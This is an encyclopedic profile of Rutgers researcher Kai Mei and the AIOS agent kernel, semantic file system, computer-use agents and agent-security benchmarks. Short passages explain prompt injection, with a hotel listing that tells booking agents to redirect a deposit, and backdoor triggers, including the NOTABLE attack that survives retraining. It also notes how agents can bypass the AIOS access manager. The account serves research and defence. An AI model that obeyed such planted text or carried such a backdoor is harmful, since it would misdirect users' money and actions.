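# Kai Mei: research on operating systems and security for language model agents

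## Kai Mei's education, affiliation and research record

Kai Mei is a researcher at Rutgers University in New Jersey, whose computer science department still listed Mei as a graduate student in July 2026. Mei works on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a person, and is the first author of *AIOS* (2024), a system that manages agents much as an operating system manages ordinary programs. Mei has also helped build a file system that takes commands in plain language, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and benchmarks that measure how often an attacker can get an agent to work against its user. Almost all of this is joint work, and Mei's role varies considerably from paper to paper.

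### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that produces text in response to a prompt. An agent is a program in which an LLM plans steps and carries them out using stored memory and tools, which are outside functions the agent can call, such as a flight search, a payment or a file operation. An agent can use these tools to book a trip to Lisbon, while an LLM on its own can only describe one.

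Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight from Newark to Lisbon on 12 May for under $700. The agent's LLM, called its backbone model, has no connection to any airline, so the software around it, the agent framework, handles the search. The framework builds a prompt from the traveller's request, a description of each available tool and some notes from earlier trips. The backbone model returns a short text in a fixed format, such as the name of the flight-search tool with a date and two airports. The framework runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the framework stops the process, so a single booking can take many calls.

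Finding the right notes can be hard because a relevant note may share no words with what the agent is looking for. The traveller may once have written "no red-eyes please", for example, and the agent now needs something about departure times. Frameworks commonly handle this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A common measure of closeness for two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The framework computes this number for every stored note and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt.

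*AIOS* also uses a travel agent as an example. Such an agent needs the LLM to look up preferences, choose tools and write replies, but it also needs ordinary services such as reading the disk and running other software. The authors object that existing frameworks give agents direct access to these resources. Operating systems solved the same problem for ordinary programs with a kernel, which controls programs' access to shared resources. A program that needs a file makes a system call, a request to the kernel to do something on its behalf. Under that arrangement, the booking agent would request the scan of the traveller's passport from the kernel, which would determine whether and when to fetch it.

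Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a dishonest hotel owner could hide a line in a web listing telling booking agents to send the deposit to a different account. The framework pastes the listing into the same prompt as the traveller's request, and the backbone model has no dependable way to tell the owner's instructions from the traveller's. This is indirect injection, because the text arrives in a tool result. The injection would be direct if the traveller had copied a ready-made prompt from a forum with the same line hidden in it, because the line would then be in the user's prompt.

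A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker who can tamper with a model's training might make a booking agent built on it favour one airline whenever a request includes a particular odd phrase. The agent books normally otherwise, so tests without the phrase don't reveal the backdoor.

Researchers usually score attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If they plant the hotel owner's line in 200 booking tasks and the agent pays the wrong account in 90, the ASR is 45%. This rate applies only to those tasks under that attack and is not the chance that a real traveller loses money.

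### Doctorate and affiliation

Mei was a first-year PhD student at Rutgers at the time of ACL 2023, the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference, according to Mei's speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. By autumn 2024, Mei was a third-year PhD student advised by Rutgers professor Yongfeng Zhang. Both dates are consistent with a start in autumn 2022.

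Mei has done at least one industry internship, at AWS Agentic AI, a team in Amazon's cloud business. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that helps computer-use agents predict the results of their actions by looking up tutorials. Mei did this work as an intern, according to a footnote, and all six co-authors worked on the AWS team. The paper came out in October 2025 but doesn't give the dates of the internship.

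Rutgers scheduled Mei's qualifying exam for 8 April 2026. American doctoral students normally take this exam before the dissertation, so Mei had presumably not finished the degree by then. The exam abstract, *Evolving Multimodal Agents through Knowledge-grounded Simulation and Synthesis* (Mei, 2026), covers agents that work from screen images as well as text. It combines the internship project with a second project, GUIDED, in which an agent trains on practice tasks and automatic checks generated with help from the model's own knowledge of coding. It does not mention AIOS or security. If the dissertation follows the abstract, it will be about agents that improve with little human labelling, which readers who know Mei only from AIOS might not expect.

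The contact on the exam notice is Dimitris Metaxas, another Rutgers professor, who sits on the committee with three colleagues. Zhang is not on the committee, although an adviser normally would be. According to *Wujiang Xu's homepage*, Xu, a fellow doctoral student and co-author, worked with Zhang from May 2024 to June 2025 and now works with Metaxas. Mei may have made the same move, but this is a guess because the notice doesn't name an adviser.

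Rutgers University's *Events* (2026) also lists qualifying exams for two other members of the AIOS team, Mingyu Jin on 6 May and Ruosong Ye on 13 May.

The latest evidence of Mei's position is a July 2026 copy of Rutgers University's graduate student list, which includes Mei. The list itself is undated, and departments can be slow to remove names, so it is weaker evidence than the April exam. Web searches find no record of a defence, a completed dissertation or a later job, or of where Mei studied before Rutgers.

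### From backdoors to agents

Mei's first publications were about backdoors, with Shiqing Ma as the last author and Zhenting Wang as a regular co-author. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted the earliest of them in September 2022. Submissions were due that May, so Mei was probably working with Ma and Wang before the doctorate began. Wang led that paper and the next, UNICORN, which ICLR, another major conference, chose as a spotlight in January 2023. Both papers present defences that try to recover the trigger an attacker has planted in a suspect model. Mei then led NOTABLE, the ACL 2023 paper, which presents an attack using a backdoor designed to survive when somebody else retrains the model for a new task.

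Mei moved into agent research during 2023, in Zhang's group. Mei joined Yingqiang Ge and Wenyue Hua on OpenAGI, a platform on which an LLM chains specialist models to solve multi-step tasks, and NeurIPS accepted the paper in September. Mei also worked with Zhang and Shuyuan Xu on LightLM, a small language model for recommending products, and with Hua on WarAgent, in which LLM agents play countries in simulated world wars. AIOS followed in March 2024. Mei was a maintainer of the public code for both OpenAGI and AIOS.

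Mei later returned to security research, this time on agents. A backdoor like NOTABLE's sits inside the model, so the attacker has to reach the model before its user does. Agents are easier to attack, because attackers can use web pages, emails and stored files, and Mei's two later benchmarks deal largely with such attacks. Mei has not publicly explained any of these changes in research. Their timing is consistent with a student moving from one research group to another, and the earlier training in attacks would have been useful in the second group.

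### Collaborators

Zhang is the last author of most of the agent papers and the corresponding author of AIOS. Ge led OpenAGI, worked on AIOS and is the last author of the 2026 benchmark ClawSafety. Apart from Mei's adviser, Ge is Mei's longest-running collaborator. Hua led WarAgent. The first version of AIOS had six authors: Mei, Zelong Li, Shuyuan Xu, Ruosong Ye, Ge and Zhang. A later version added Xi Zhu, Wujiang Xu, Jin and Hua.

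Jin and Wujiang Xu each led a paper on which Mei was one of many authors. Both papers are listed on Mei's author page in the ACL Anthology, the Association for Computational Linguistics' paper archive.

Jin's paper, *Exploring Concept Depth*, is about where in an LLM a concept can be detected. An LLM processes text through a stack of layers, and Jin and colleagues tested the activity at each layer to find out how early it held enough information to solve a given task. They used factual, emotional and inferential tasks on three model families, Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen. Shallow layers were typically enough for the simpler tasks, while the more complex ones needed deeper layers. Adding noise to the input, or storing the model's weights at lower precision, pushed the point of detection deeper. Hua and Zhenting Wang were both co-authors, so the team included both earlier and later collaborators of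 Mei's.

Xu's paper, *iAgent*, is closer to Mei's own subject. Recommender systems serve the platforms that run them, and *iAgent* proposes putting an agent between the platform and the user. The agent follows the user's instructions, given in ordinary language, and uses tools to gather information. A second version also remembers the user's feedback. On four datasets that the authors built for the purpose, the approach beat the best earlier methods by an average of 16.6% on measures of ranking quality. The authors also found that it reduced echo chambers and helped less active users, whose preferences count for little when a system learns from everyone's data together. The datasets don't account for the possibility that a live platform might change its behaviour in response to such agents.

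### Mei's place on the main papers

In computer science, the first author has usually done the most work, and the last is usually the senior researcher. Mei is first author of NOTABLE, AIOS and R-WoM, and joint first author of the paper on the semantic file system, which takes commands in plain language. On Cerebrum, a kit for building agents on top of AIOS, Mei is the second of three authors, after Balaji Rama and before Zhang.

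The attack benchmarks are mainly other people's projects. Mei is third of eight authors on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents and defences against them. The second benchmark, *ClawSafety* (2026), is by Wei, Yunbei Zhang of Tulane University and colleagues, and lists Mei fourth of eight, with Rutgers as affiliation. A middle place in a long author list can mean months of work or a few useful conversations, so neither benchmark's findings can be credited chiefly to Mei.

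Several researchers share the name Kai Mei, and author pages compiled by software can mix them up. It is hard to tell from a title alone which of them wrote a paper. One paper listed under the name is probably by the Rutgers Mei, although it has little to do with operating systems or backdoors. In it, Yunsheng Ma and colleagues used an LLM to write driving programs for a simulated car and to revise them after comments from human drivers. The paper appeared in the Findings volume of EMNLP 2024, another language-processing conference, and the Rutgers Mei had one paper accepted there that September.

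### Public statements on AI risk

No known interview, talk or post gives Mei's personal views on AI risk or governance. The only presentation on Underline is the technical talk on NOTABLE. The papers are therefore the only evidence of Mei's views, and nearly all of them have several authors, so they show what Mei agreed to publish but not what Mei would say alone.

The two papers share a theme. *AIOS* objects to frameworks that let agents reach system resources directly, and Wei and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends on both the backbone model and all the software around it. This suggests that Mei regards the surrounding software as a proper place for safety work. Neither paper shows how dangerous Mei thinks advanced AI might become or what Mei thinks governments should do about it.

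The exam abstract is the closest thing to a statement under Mei's name alone. In it, Mei calls reliance on "human-in-the-loop supervision" a severe bottleneck for agents and argues that they can keep improving with little of it. Mei means supervision during training, and describes it as expensive, hard to scale up and too narrow to cover the variety of real computer use. The phrase is easy to misread because in debates about AI safety, a human in the loop is often a person who must approve an action before a machine takes it. Mei does not discuss in the abstract whether a person should approve what a finished agent does.

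## An operating system kernel for agents

Agents on the same machine usually share one backbone model, which runs on a graphics processor (GPU) with limited memory. *AIOS* describes what happens when nothing coordinates the agents. If an agent's prompt doesn't fit in the remaining GPU memory, it fails to load, and the agent has to keep trying until there is room. The failed attempts waste GPU time that other agents could have used. An agent that sends a lot of prompts can also keep the others waiting. *AIOS* proposes a kernel that stands between the agents and the model and decides whose prompt runs next.

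### Two versions of the analogy

The name AIOS is a few months older than the system. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023) used it in *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* for an imagined operating system "with soul". Mei was not one of the paper's six authors, but four of them later worked on the real system. In their analogy, the LLM is the kernel. The context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, corresponds to memory, and external storage corresponds to files. The LLM would break each request into steps and choose the tools. It might also schedule users' prompts when demand exceeded what the tools could handle.

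In AIOS, the LLM is a core, like one of the cores in a computer's processor, and a separate kernel written in ordinary Python decides when it runs. Developers can test such code and expect it to apply the same rule every time, which they can't expect of an LLM. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of analogies between LLMs and computers, describes AIOS as treating the LLM as the kernel. That is true of the 2023 vision but not of the system Mei led.

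### The path of a request

Suppose the agent looking for a flight to Lisbon runs on AIOS. Its developer built it with the AIOS development kit, which offers three kinds of request: chatting with the model, using a tool and operating on a file. The kernel turns each request into system calls. One call might read the agent's notes from memory, another might generate text with the model, and a third might run the flight search.

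Each call gets its own thread, a part of a program that can wait without holding up the rest. The scheduler then places the call in the queue for the model, memory, storage or tools, and the matching part of the kernel takes calls from that queue. The scheduler holds all the queues, so it sets the order of work for the whole system. The flight search can run while the model processes another agent's prompt. The result goes back to the agent through the kit, and the agent makes its next request.

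Agents built with other frameworks can also run on AIOS. An adapter replaces the framework's functions for calling models and tools with the AIOS equivalents, so the agent's code doesn't have to change. The kernel also gives every model the same interface, whether it is a small model on the local GPU or a commercial model, such as GPT or Claude, accessed over the internet.

A long answer could keep other agents waiting for the model, so the kernel can pause it and run another agent's prompt. The kernel can save the text so far and later have the model continue from it, which works even for commercial models that return only text. With an open model, the kernel can instead save the state of the search, meaning the partial answers still under consideration and their scores. If time runs out before the model produces its first word, the kernel saves the intermediate calculations on the prompt.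 The authors compared final outputs with and without pauses on two open models, and both methods scored a perfect 1.0 on two measures of text similarity. They did not report the same check for a commercial model.

The kernel also manages each agent's history, such as past messages and tool results. It gives each agent a block of the computer's working memory, small enough for its contents to fit in the model's context window. When the block is 80% full, a threshold that developers can change, the kernel moves the least recently used items to disk, where the agent can still read them.

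However, recency may be a poor guide to what an agent needs. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a paper from IBM, Steinder and Franke (2026) point out that "a fact from step 1 may be critical at step 19". The traveller's $700 limit is such a fact. They are writing about what to keep in the context window, and AIOS doesn't delete what it moves, but the agent has to request an old item to get it back. The sample code in the *AIOS* appendix differs from the main text. It counts all agents' items together and, when the total passes the limit, moves items belonging to whichever agent is writing. An agent with a short history could therefore have that history moved to disk because other agents had filled the memory.

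Some tools can serve only a limited number of agents at once, so the kernel counts the running copies of each tool. If the next request in the queue is for a tool that has reached its limit, the kernel skips to the first request that can run. It also checks a tool's inputs before running it, because models sometimes get the format wrong.

The access manager controls agents' access to each other's data. Each agent has a privilege group, and only members of that group can read its history or tool logs. Before an irreversible operation, such as deleting a file or changing privileges, the kernel asks the user to confirm. The group check is based only on which agent is asking, not why, so it may not protect against prompt injection.

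The group-check code printed in the paper's appendix mistakenly looks up the requesting agent's own group instead of the group of the agent whose data it is requesting. The working software may not have this error, but none of the paper's experiments test access control, so they give no evidence that the protection works.

### Choosing the order

AIOS offers two standard scheduling rules. First-in-first-out runs each job to the end in order of arrival. Round robin gives each job a short slice of time in turn, so the kernel must be able to pause the model. An illustrative example, which ignores the time lost in switching between jobs, shows that neither rule is always faster.

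Suppose three jobs arrive together and need 8, 2 and 2 units of the model's time. First-in-first-out finishes them at 8, 10 and 12, an average of 10. Round robin with slices of 2 finishes the short jobs at 4 and 6 and the long one at 12, an average of 7.3, because the short jobs don't have to wait for the long one to finish.

Now suppose that each job needs 4 units. First-in-first-out finishes them at 4, 8 and 12, an average of 8. Round robin finishes them at 8, 10 and 12, an average of 10, because it switches among all three and completes none early. The last job finishes at 12 under both rules, since the order doesn't affect the total amount of work.

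### The experiments

The authors ran their speed tests with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8b and Mistral-7b, on a single Nvidia A5000 GPU with 24 GB of memory. The Llama model's weights take up about 16 GB at the precision the authors chose, which leaves little room for prompts. Up to 250 agents ran at the same time, but the model could process only one prompt at a time.

The most detailed results come from agents built with ReAct, a simple framework that alternates reasoning and action. The agents used the Llama model to solve HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A wait is the time from when an agent submits a request until it has the full response, and the 90th-percentile wait is the length that nine in ten waits did not exceed.

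| Times in minutes | Total | Average wait | 90th-percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| AIOS, first-in-first-out | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| AIOS, round robin | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Either rule roughly halved the total time and cut the average wait by about two-thirds. The choice between them made much less difference. Round robin took 3.1 minutes longer in total, which the authors attribute to switching overhead, but its 90th-percentile wait was shorter because it treats late arrivals more fairly. HumanEval problems are all fairly short, so this test is probably closer to the example with three equal jobs. A mixture of quick lookups and long research tasks might favour round robin more.

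The paper's headline speed-up of 2.1 times comes from agents built with another framework, Reflexion, on the same Llama model. It is a gain in throughput, which the authors define as the number of AIOS system calls completed per second. Agents running without AIOS make no such calls, so the authors presumably counted the equivalent requests.

A separate test measured how AIOS affects agents' performance on tasks, using GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, with five frameworks and four benchmarks. No success rate fell, and the largest rise was 2.8 percentage points, from 45.9% to 48.7% on a set of coding tasks. On HumanEval, ReAct agents went from 48.8% to 50.6%, or three more problems out of 164, and two of the five frameworks didn't change. The paper gives one figure for each setting, without a range, so some of these gains could be chance.

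The authors credit the gains to clearer prompts, checks on tool inputs and handling of tool conflicts. Developers could add the first two to an agent framework without using a kernel. The test is better evidence that AIOS doesn't harm performance than that it makes agents more capable.

Mei and coauthors also raised the number of agents from 250 to 2,000, repeating HumanEval problems so that each had a task. With AIOS, total time and average wait grew roughly linearly with the number of agents, while without it they grew faster. Each extra agent therefore seems to add a roughly constant amount of time under AIOS. Waits still get longer as agents are added, because they all queue for the same model.

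### A fair comparison?

AIOS's gains depend on the comparison, which in these tests was with agents that keep retrying on a model that handles one prompt at a time. Software for running LLMs could already handle several at once. Lin and colleagues explain that a system called Orca introduced continuous batching, in which new requests join a group that the GPU is already processing. Another system, vLLM, divides the memory for each request into small pages and assigns them as needed, so more requests fit on the GPU. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the demands that coding agents place on such software, lists both methods among those used in modern serving systems.

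AIOS can use vLLM to run a model, but the AIOS paper doesn't compare AIOS with vLLM managing its own requests. The tests show that an orderly queue is much better than uncoordinated retries, but not that AIOS would double the speed of a well-run model server, where it might add very little.

A later experiment supports this doubt, although it didn't involve AIOS. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sits between agents and a model and manages their requests. In tests on two local model servers with ten agents each, all the agents finished even without HiveMind, because the servers queued the requests themselves. HiveMind shortened the runs only slightly, from 30.5 to 28.5 seconds on one server and from 3.9 to 3.6 seconds on the other. Ten agents are far fewer than 250, but the result suggests that ordinary local software already avoids much of the problem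 AIOS was built to solve.

The results differ when agents use a commercial model through an online service with strict limits. Agyemang and colleagues simulated such a service and found that 73% to 100% of uncoordinated agents failed when ten or more were competing. HiveMind reduced this to between 0% and 18%. Its most important feature was central control of retries. In a simulation with 11 agents, 64% failed when the researchers turned that feature off, and 82% failed when HiveMind only limited the number of simultaneous requests. The simulated agents gave up at the first error that reached them, whereas the agents in the *AIOS* tests kept trying, so the figures aren't comparable. The HiveMind results do suggest that a kernel for online models needs to handle the service's errors as well as keep a queue.

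Other work also offers some support for AIOS's general approach. *Astraea* (2025), which presents another scheduler for agents, argues that existing serving systems suit single questions better than agents, which alternate between using the model and waiting for tools. A server that handles each request separately can't detect that one of them is the last step of a task. Autellix, a scheduler that takes all of an agent's work into account, achieved 4 to 15 times the throughput of plain vLLM, according to *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026).

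So scheduling designed for agents can bring large gains even over good modern software. But Autellix prioritizes requests by how much model time the agent's whole program has already used, which the two rules tested in AIOS ignore. The AIOS paper leaves more sophisticated scheduling to future work. Autellix's success therefore supports the idea that agents need their own scheduler, but it isn't evidence for the particular one in AIOS.

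### Operating system or layer?

The authors state that the AIOS kernel never touches the hardware directly and relies on an ordinary operating system, such as Windows or Linux, to do so. They argue that AIOS is still an operating system because it shares a scarce processor among competing programs, pauses and resumes their work, moves data between memory and disk, and controls who can read what. They also argue that agents using the development kit can't manipulate resources directly.

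The last point is the weakest part of the comparison. In an ordinary operating system, a program can't choose to avoid the kernel, because the protections operate at a level below the program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that the software running agents doesn't always have such a barrier beneath it. A caption in the AIOS paper mentions requests that agents send straight to the ordinary kernel. An agent that reads a file this way would bypass the AIOS access manager, and only the ordinary system's permissions would apply.

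Other designs are meant to close this gap. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a minimal kernel that runs at the computer's highest privilege level, with each agent in an isolated capsule above it. The agents cannot call this kernel. This design is closer to a traditional operating system, but it would require much deeper changes to the machine.

Papers from 2026 classify AIOS differently. *CrabOS* (2026), which proposes a system shared by people and AI, lists AIOS as an agent operating system. Lin and colleagues call it an early prototype of one. In *AgentOS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) say that their proposed kernel builds on early AIOS frameworks. By contrast, *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* groups AIOS with Autellix among systems for serving models to agents.

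In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) match AIOS to only the half of their proposed architecture that runs and coordinates agents. The other half determines what agents are authorized to do and records why they acted. Linux and Windows remain outside the architecture and enforce its limits on the machine.

Steinder and Franke credit AIOS with helping to show that the operating system analogy is productive, but argue that a true agent operating system doesn't exist yet. They say it would need standard definitions and guarantees, so that an agent written for one platform could run on another. Even then, they expect it to be a third layer on top of ordinary operating systems and cloud software.

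Much of this dispute is about the term "operating system", and these authors largely agree on where AIOS sits. "A layer above an operating system" describes its position more accurately, but "operating system" is a reasonable description of the work it does, as long as readers don't assume that it offers the same protection.

The paper appeared in 2025 at the Second Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), according to the reference list of *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026). Rutgers is offering the technology for licensing. An undated Rutgers page, *Large Language Model Agent Operating Systems*, describes a patent as pending after a provisional application, a preliminary filing that cannot itself become a patent. The page labels its performance chart as a comparison of AIOS with Linux, which is misleading because AIOS ran on top of Ubuntu, a version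 of Linux, in the paper's experiments.

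## Semantic files, developer tools and computer use

A person or an agent needs a file's name or location to open it in an ordinary file system. *From Commands to Prompts* (Shi, Mei and colleagues, 2024) presents the LLM-based Semantic File System (LSFS), which also accepts a description of what the file is about. The team designed LSFS for AIOS. It runs on top of an ordinary file system, which still stores the files.

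### From a sentence to a file

In one example, a user asks for the three papers in a collection most related to reinforcement learning in LLM training. An LLM parser, GPT-4o-mini by default, turns the request into a call to a function that searches by meaning, with the topic and the number three as arguments. The function is part of LSFS's programming interface, which can find and summarize files, change a file and summarize the change, restore an earlier version, or create a link for sharing.

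The search function then makes a system call that compares the topic with embeddings of each file's contents, which a small embedding model has already created and stored in an index. The call returns the names and contents of the three closest files. The user can reject any that don't belong, and an LLM summarizes the rest.

The authors tested the parser on 30 requests for each function, and four LLMs averaged about 90% accuracy. Ten PhD students wrote the first versions of the requests, and the authors then revised the wording based on the test results and kept the versions that scored best, so new users would probably see more errors.

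The index also has to reflect changes on the disk, so a background program called the supervisor scans the folder at intervals. When it finds that a file has changed or disappeared, it makes a system call that updates the index. The supervisor's response time was 0.6 milliseconds with 100 files and 4.4 milliseconds with 1,600. A search that runs after a change but before the next scan can still return the old contents.

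### Other ways to search

A search for "reinforcement learning" in LSFS can find a paper that only describes "training with rewards", which a keyword search would miss. However, a request for three files returns the three closest ones even if only one is relevant, whereas a keyword search with no match returns nothing. LSFS can also search by keyword, either alone or before ranking the results by meaning.

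The idea of a semantic file system dates from 1991, when Gifford and colleagues built a layer that extracted attributes from files and generated directories from them. A user could, for example, browse all the files by a given author. This works only for attributes the software can extract. Embeddings cover topics that nobody listed in advance, but their matches are harder to check, because a user can see who wrote a file but not why its similarity score is high.

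### Results for LSFS

The abstract reports retrieval at least 15% more accurate and 2.1 times faster than with a "traditional file system", but the baseline was an LLM that read the papers in batches of five and picked the most relevant.

| Files | Gemini 1.5 Flash without LSFS | GPT-4o-mini without LSFS | Either model with LSFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 77.3% | 69.1% | 91.3% |
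| 40 | 70.9% | 69.2% | 93.4% |
| 120 | 35.2% | 63.8% | 92.9% |

The smallest gain is 14 percentage points (18% in relative terms), and LSFS was 2 to 13 times faster. With LSFS, both models had the same accuracy at every size, which suggests that the embeddings find the files and the LLM contributes little. The test therefore shows that searching an index beats having an LLM reread everything, which is useful but not surprising. A comparison with an ordinary embedding search tool would have shown what LSFS itself adds.

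For keyword search, the authors report that LSFS had an F1 score of 0.891 with 10 files, 0.900 with 20 and 0.909 with 40. F1 combines precision, the share of returned files that are correct, with recall, the share of correct files that are returned, and is high only when both are high. The Mac's built-in search window scored between 0.817 and 0.840. The standard text-search command, grep, scored 1.000 at every size when the authors had converted the files to clean text, but no more than 0.402 when the conversion left formatting errors. Grep is therefore still better for finding exact words in clean text, but LSFS users don't have to prepare the files or write the command. The paper doesn't give the number of queries in either retrieval test.

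The authors claim 100% success in rollback, but they reported only how long it took to restore files across 5 to 40 versions, which was under a minute. They tested sharing with 20 requests, and LSFS produced a working link for all of them. The baselines were LLMs and coding agents that had to write their own file-sharing code, and the best succeeded in 10% of cases. LSFS had a much easier job because it had a ready-made function connected to Google Drive. The test was also small enough that a system that fails one time in ten would still get 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

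The ten students also timed themselves on file operations. They averaged 28 seconds with LSFS and 212 with Linux commands, but they spent 154 of those 212 seconds learning the command. A user who already knew the command would need about 59 seconds, which is still slower than LSFS.

### A misread deletion

Suppose the traveller from the Lisbon example types "Delete my old Lisbon drafts". The LSFS system call for deletion accepts a file name or a keyword. Given a keyword, it removes every file that contains that keyword. If the parser passes on only "Lisbon", the call also covers the flight receipt and the hotel booking. If the deletion empties the folder, LSFS deletes the folder too.

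LSFS shows the user the parsed request before running it and, like the AIOS kernel, asks for confirmation. A list of the files would give the traveller a good chance of noticing the receipt. A message that read only "delete: Lisbon" would look like the original request, and asking twice, as LSFS does, wouldn't make it clearer. Confirmation also works only if the user is paying attention, and an agent may make the request while its user is away.

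Shi and colleagues found that retrieval picked the wrong files in 13% to 17% of cases without user confirmation and in none with it. The zero error rate depends on the user catching every mistake, and people who approve dozens of file operations a day are unlikely to be that careful.

Rollback is more useful against a mistaken edit, because LSFS saves the old contents when it modifies a file and the user can restore them. The paper describes this for modified files but not for deleted ones, so the traveller can't be sure of getting the receipt back. The supervisor wouldn't help, since it would remove the deleted file from the index. Rollback requests also go through the parser, and two of the four LLMs misread one in six of them at the first attempt. Rollback also can't recall a file that LSFS has already shared with the wrong person. The same limits apply when the bad request comes from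 an attacker's text in a file.

### Sharing agents

*Cerebrum (AIOS SDK)* (Rama, Mei and Zhang, 2025) describes the development kit for AIOS and a public hub for agents. A developer builds an agent from four layers (LLM, memory, storage and tools), each connected to the matching part of the kernel. The developer can then upload the agent to the hub under an author, name and version number, and others can load it with one line of code or talk to it on a web page.

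The authors built four example agents with Cerebrum, from a plain chatbot to one that uses tools. These show that Cerebrum can support different designs, but the paper has no benchmark scores or user study to show that it makes development faster or agents better.

Rama and colleagues acknowledge that nobody vets the agents on the hub. Cerebrum checks the integrity of downloads, which can reveal that a package was damaged or altered, but not that its author uploaded something harmful. One-line loading increases the risk because it makes it easy to run a stranger's agent without reading its code.

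### Scheduling by urgency

The two schedulers in AIOS, first-in-first-out and round robin, order requests without regard to their content. *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (Hua, Ding and colleagues, 2025), on which Mei is fifth of seven authors, proposes reading each request before placing it in the queue.

A small language model rates the urgency of each request on a five-level scale borrowed from emergency medicine, and another predictor estimates the length of the answer. The scheduler runs the most urgent requests first and, among equally urgent ones, those with the least work left. An urgent request can interrupt one already running. If GPU memory runs short, the scheduler removes the stored calculations of the least urgent requests first.

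The authors built this into vLLM and tried it on about 1,000 conversations with emergency hospital services. They measured waiting time per token, the short piece of text an LLM produces at each step. Under the heaviest load, the most urgent requests waited up to 19.2 times less than under first-come-first-served. They still waited 15.5 seconds per token, so a 40-token reply would take more than ten minutes. Under the lightest load they waited 0.32 seconds per token, or about 13 seconds for the same reply.

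First-come-first-served is also an easy baseline to beat for urgent requests. In a simulated surge, the new scheduler was 8.7 times faster than first-come-first-served but only 1.7 times faster than taking the highest-priority request first, so most of the benefit probably comes from having priorities.

The scheduler depends on correct urgency ratings. In simulations, raising the error rate from 10% to 90% increased the wait for the most urgent requests from 0.02 to 0.07 seconds per token, and for the next level from 0.03 to 0.22. The average over all requests fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12, because less urgent requests moved ahead. A hospital that monitored only the average would miss the failure. Callers could also exaggerate urgency to jump the queue, and a steady stream of urgent requests could keep the others waiting indefinitely, but the authors didn't test either problem.

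### Agents that operate a computer

A computer-use agent works with ordinary software by clicking, typing and scrolling. In *LiteCUA* (2025), Mei, Zhu and three co-authors argue that such agents struggle partly because screens are designed for people. Their system presents the whole computer to the agent as a tool server, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting LLMs to tools.

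The server combines a screenshot with the accessibility tree, the structured list of screen elements that screen readers use. LiteCUA turns these into descriptions of elements, such as a button and its purpose. One module plans the task, another chooses an action, and a third converts that action into a mouse or keyboard command. Everything runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits the damage from mistakes.

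LiteCUA completed 14.66% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. Its backbone model, GPT-4o, scored 11.21% alone, and the best of three other GPT-4o agents scored 13.55%, about four tasks fewer than LiteCUA. LiteCUA completed 13 of 24 operating system tasks but none of the 47 spreadsheet tasks or 15 email tasks. The authors attribute the improvement to the way they present the computer, but LiteCUA also adds planning and separate modules, and they didn't test these changes one at a time.

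R-WoM, from Mei's internship, addresses a different weakness, which is that an agent may not be able to predict what its next click will lead to. The agent proposes several actions, and an LLM predicts the next few steps after each. The LLM bases its predictions on tutorials for the software, which R-WoM retrieves with embeddings and reranks with an LLM. The LLM then compares the predicted outcomes with one another, and the agent takes the most promising action.

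Mei and colleagues first tested whether models need this help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the correct next screen from two options 86% of the time, but only 65% of its full plans matched the correct procedure, compared with 95% when it had tutorials. They then ran agents on 87 OSWorld tasks that had tutorials. With the same model, R-WoM averaged a 38.5% success rate over three runs, against 31.2% for the best alternative, which imagined outcomes without tutorials. Success peaked when agents looked about three steps ahead.

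Choosing tasks that have tutorials favours R-WoM, so the authors also tried tasks without them, using about 1,300 tutorials generated from recordings of other tasks. The gain over the best alternative was smaller, at 2.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.9 with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The gain didn't shrink as the model improved, which is encouraging, but the paper gives no range for these scores.

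All these scores are now far below the state of the art. People completed 72.36% of the original OSWorld tasks, according to the benchmark tracker Steel.dev. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a best score of 90.2% in August 2026, and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 without an added agent framework. The comparison with LiteCUA is inexact because the benchmark's maintainers repaired faulty tasks in July 2025, after LiteCUA was tested, but the repairs can't explain a gap of more than 70 points. Better backbone models have brought much larger gains than either LiteCUA or R-WoM.

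The software around the model still matters. On the same leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in a framework from the company Pointer that also let it act by writing code. This supports Mei's interest in the agent's surroundings, but it is not evidence for LiteCUA's particular design.

High OSWorld scores also hide some weaknesses. When Dong (2026) checked the steps within each task as well as the final result in *OSWorld-Pro*, Claude Opus 5's score dropped from 83.4% to 75.7%. A harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, came out in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Scores can count only fully completed tasks or give partial credit for an average of 27 checkpoints per task, so they are comparable only if they use the same method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% for that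 model on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

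## Measuring attacks on agents

An attacker can hide a backdoor in a public model, but users often retrain a downloaded model for their own task, which can erase the backdoor. *NOTABLE* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to make the backdoor survive retraining.

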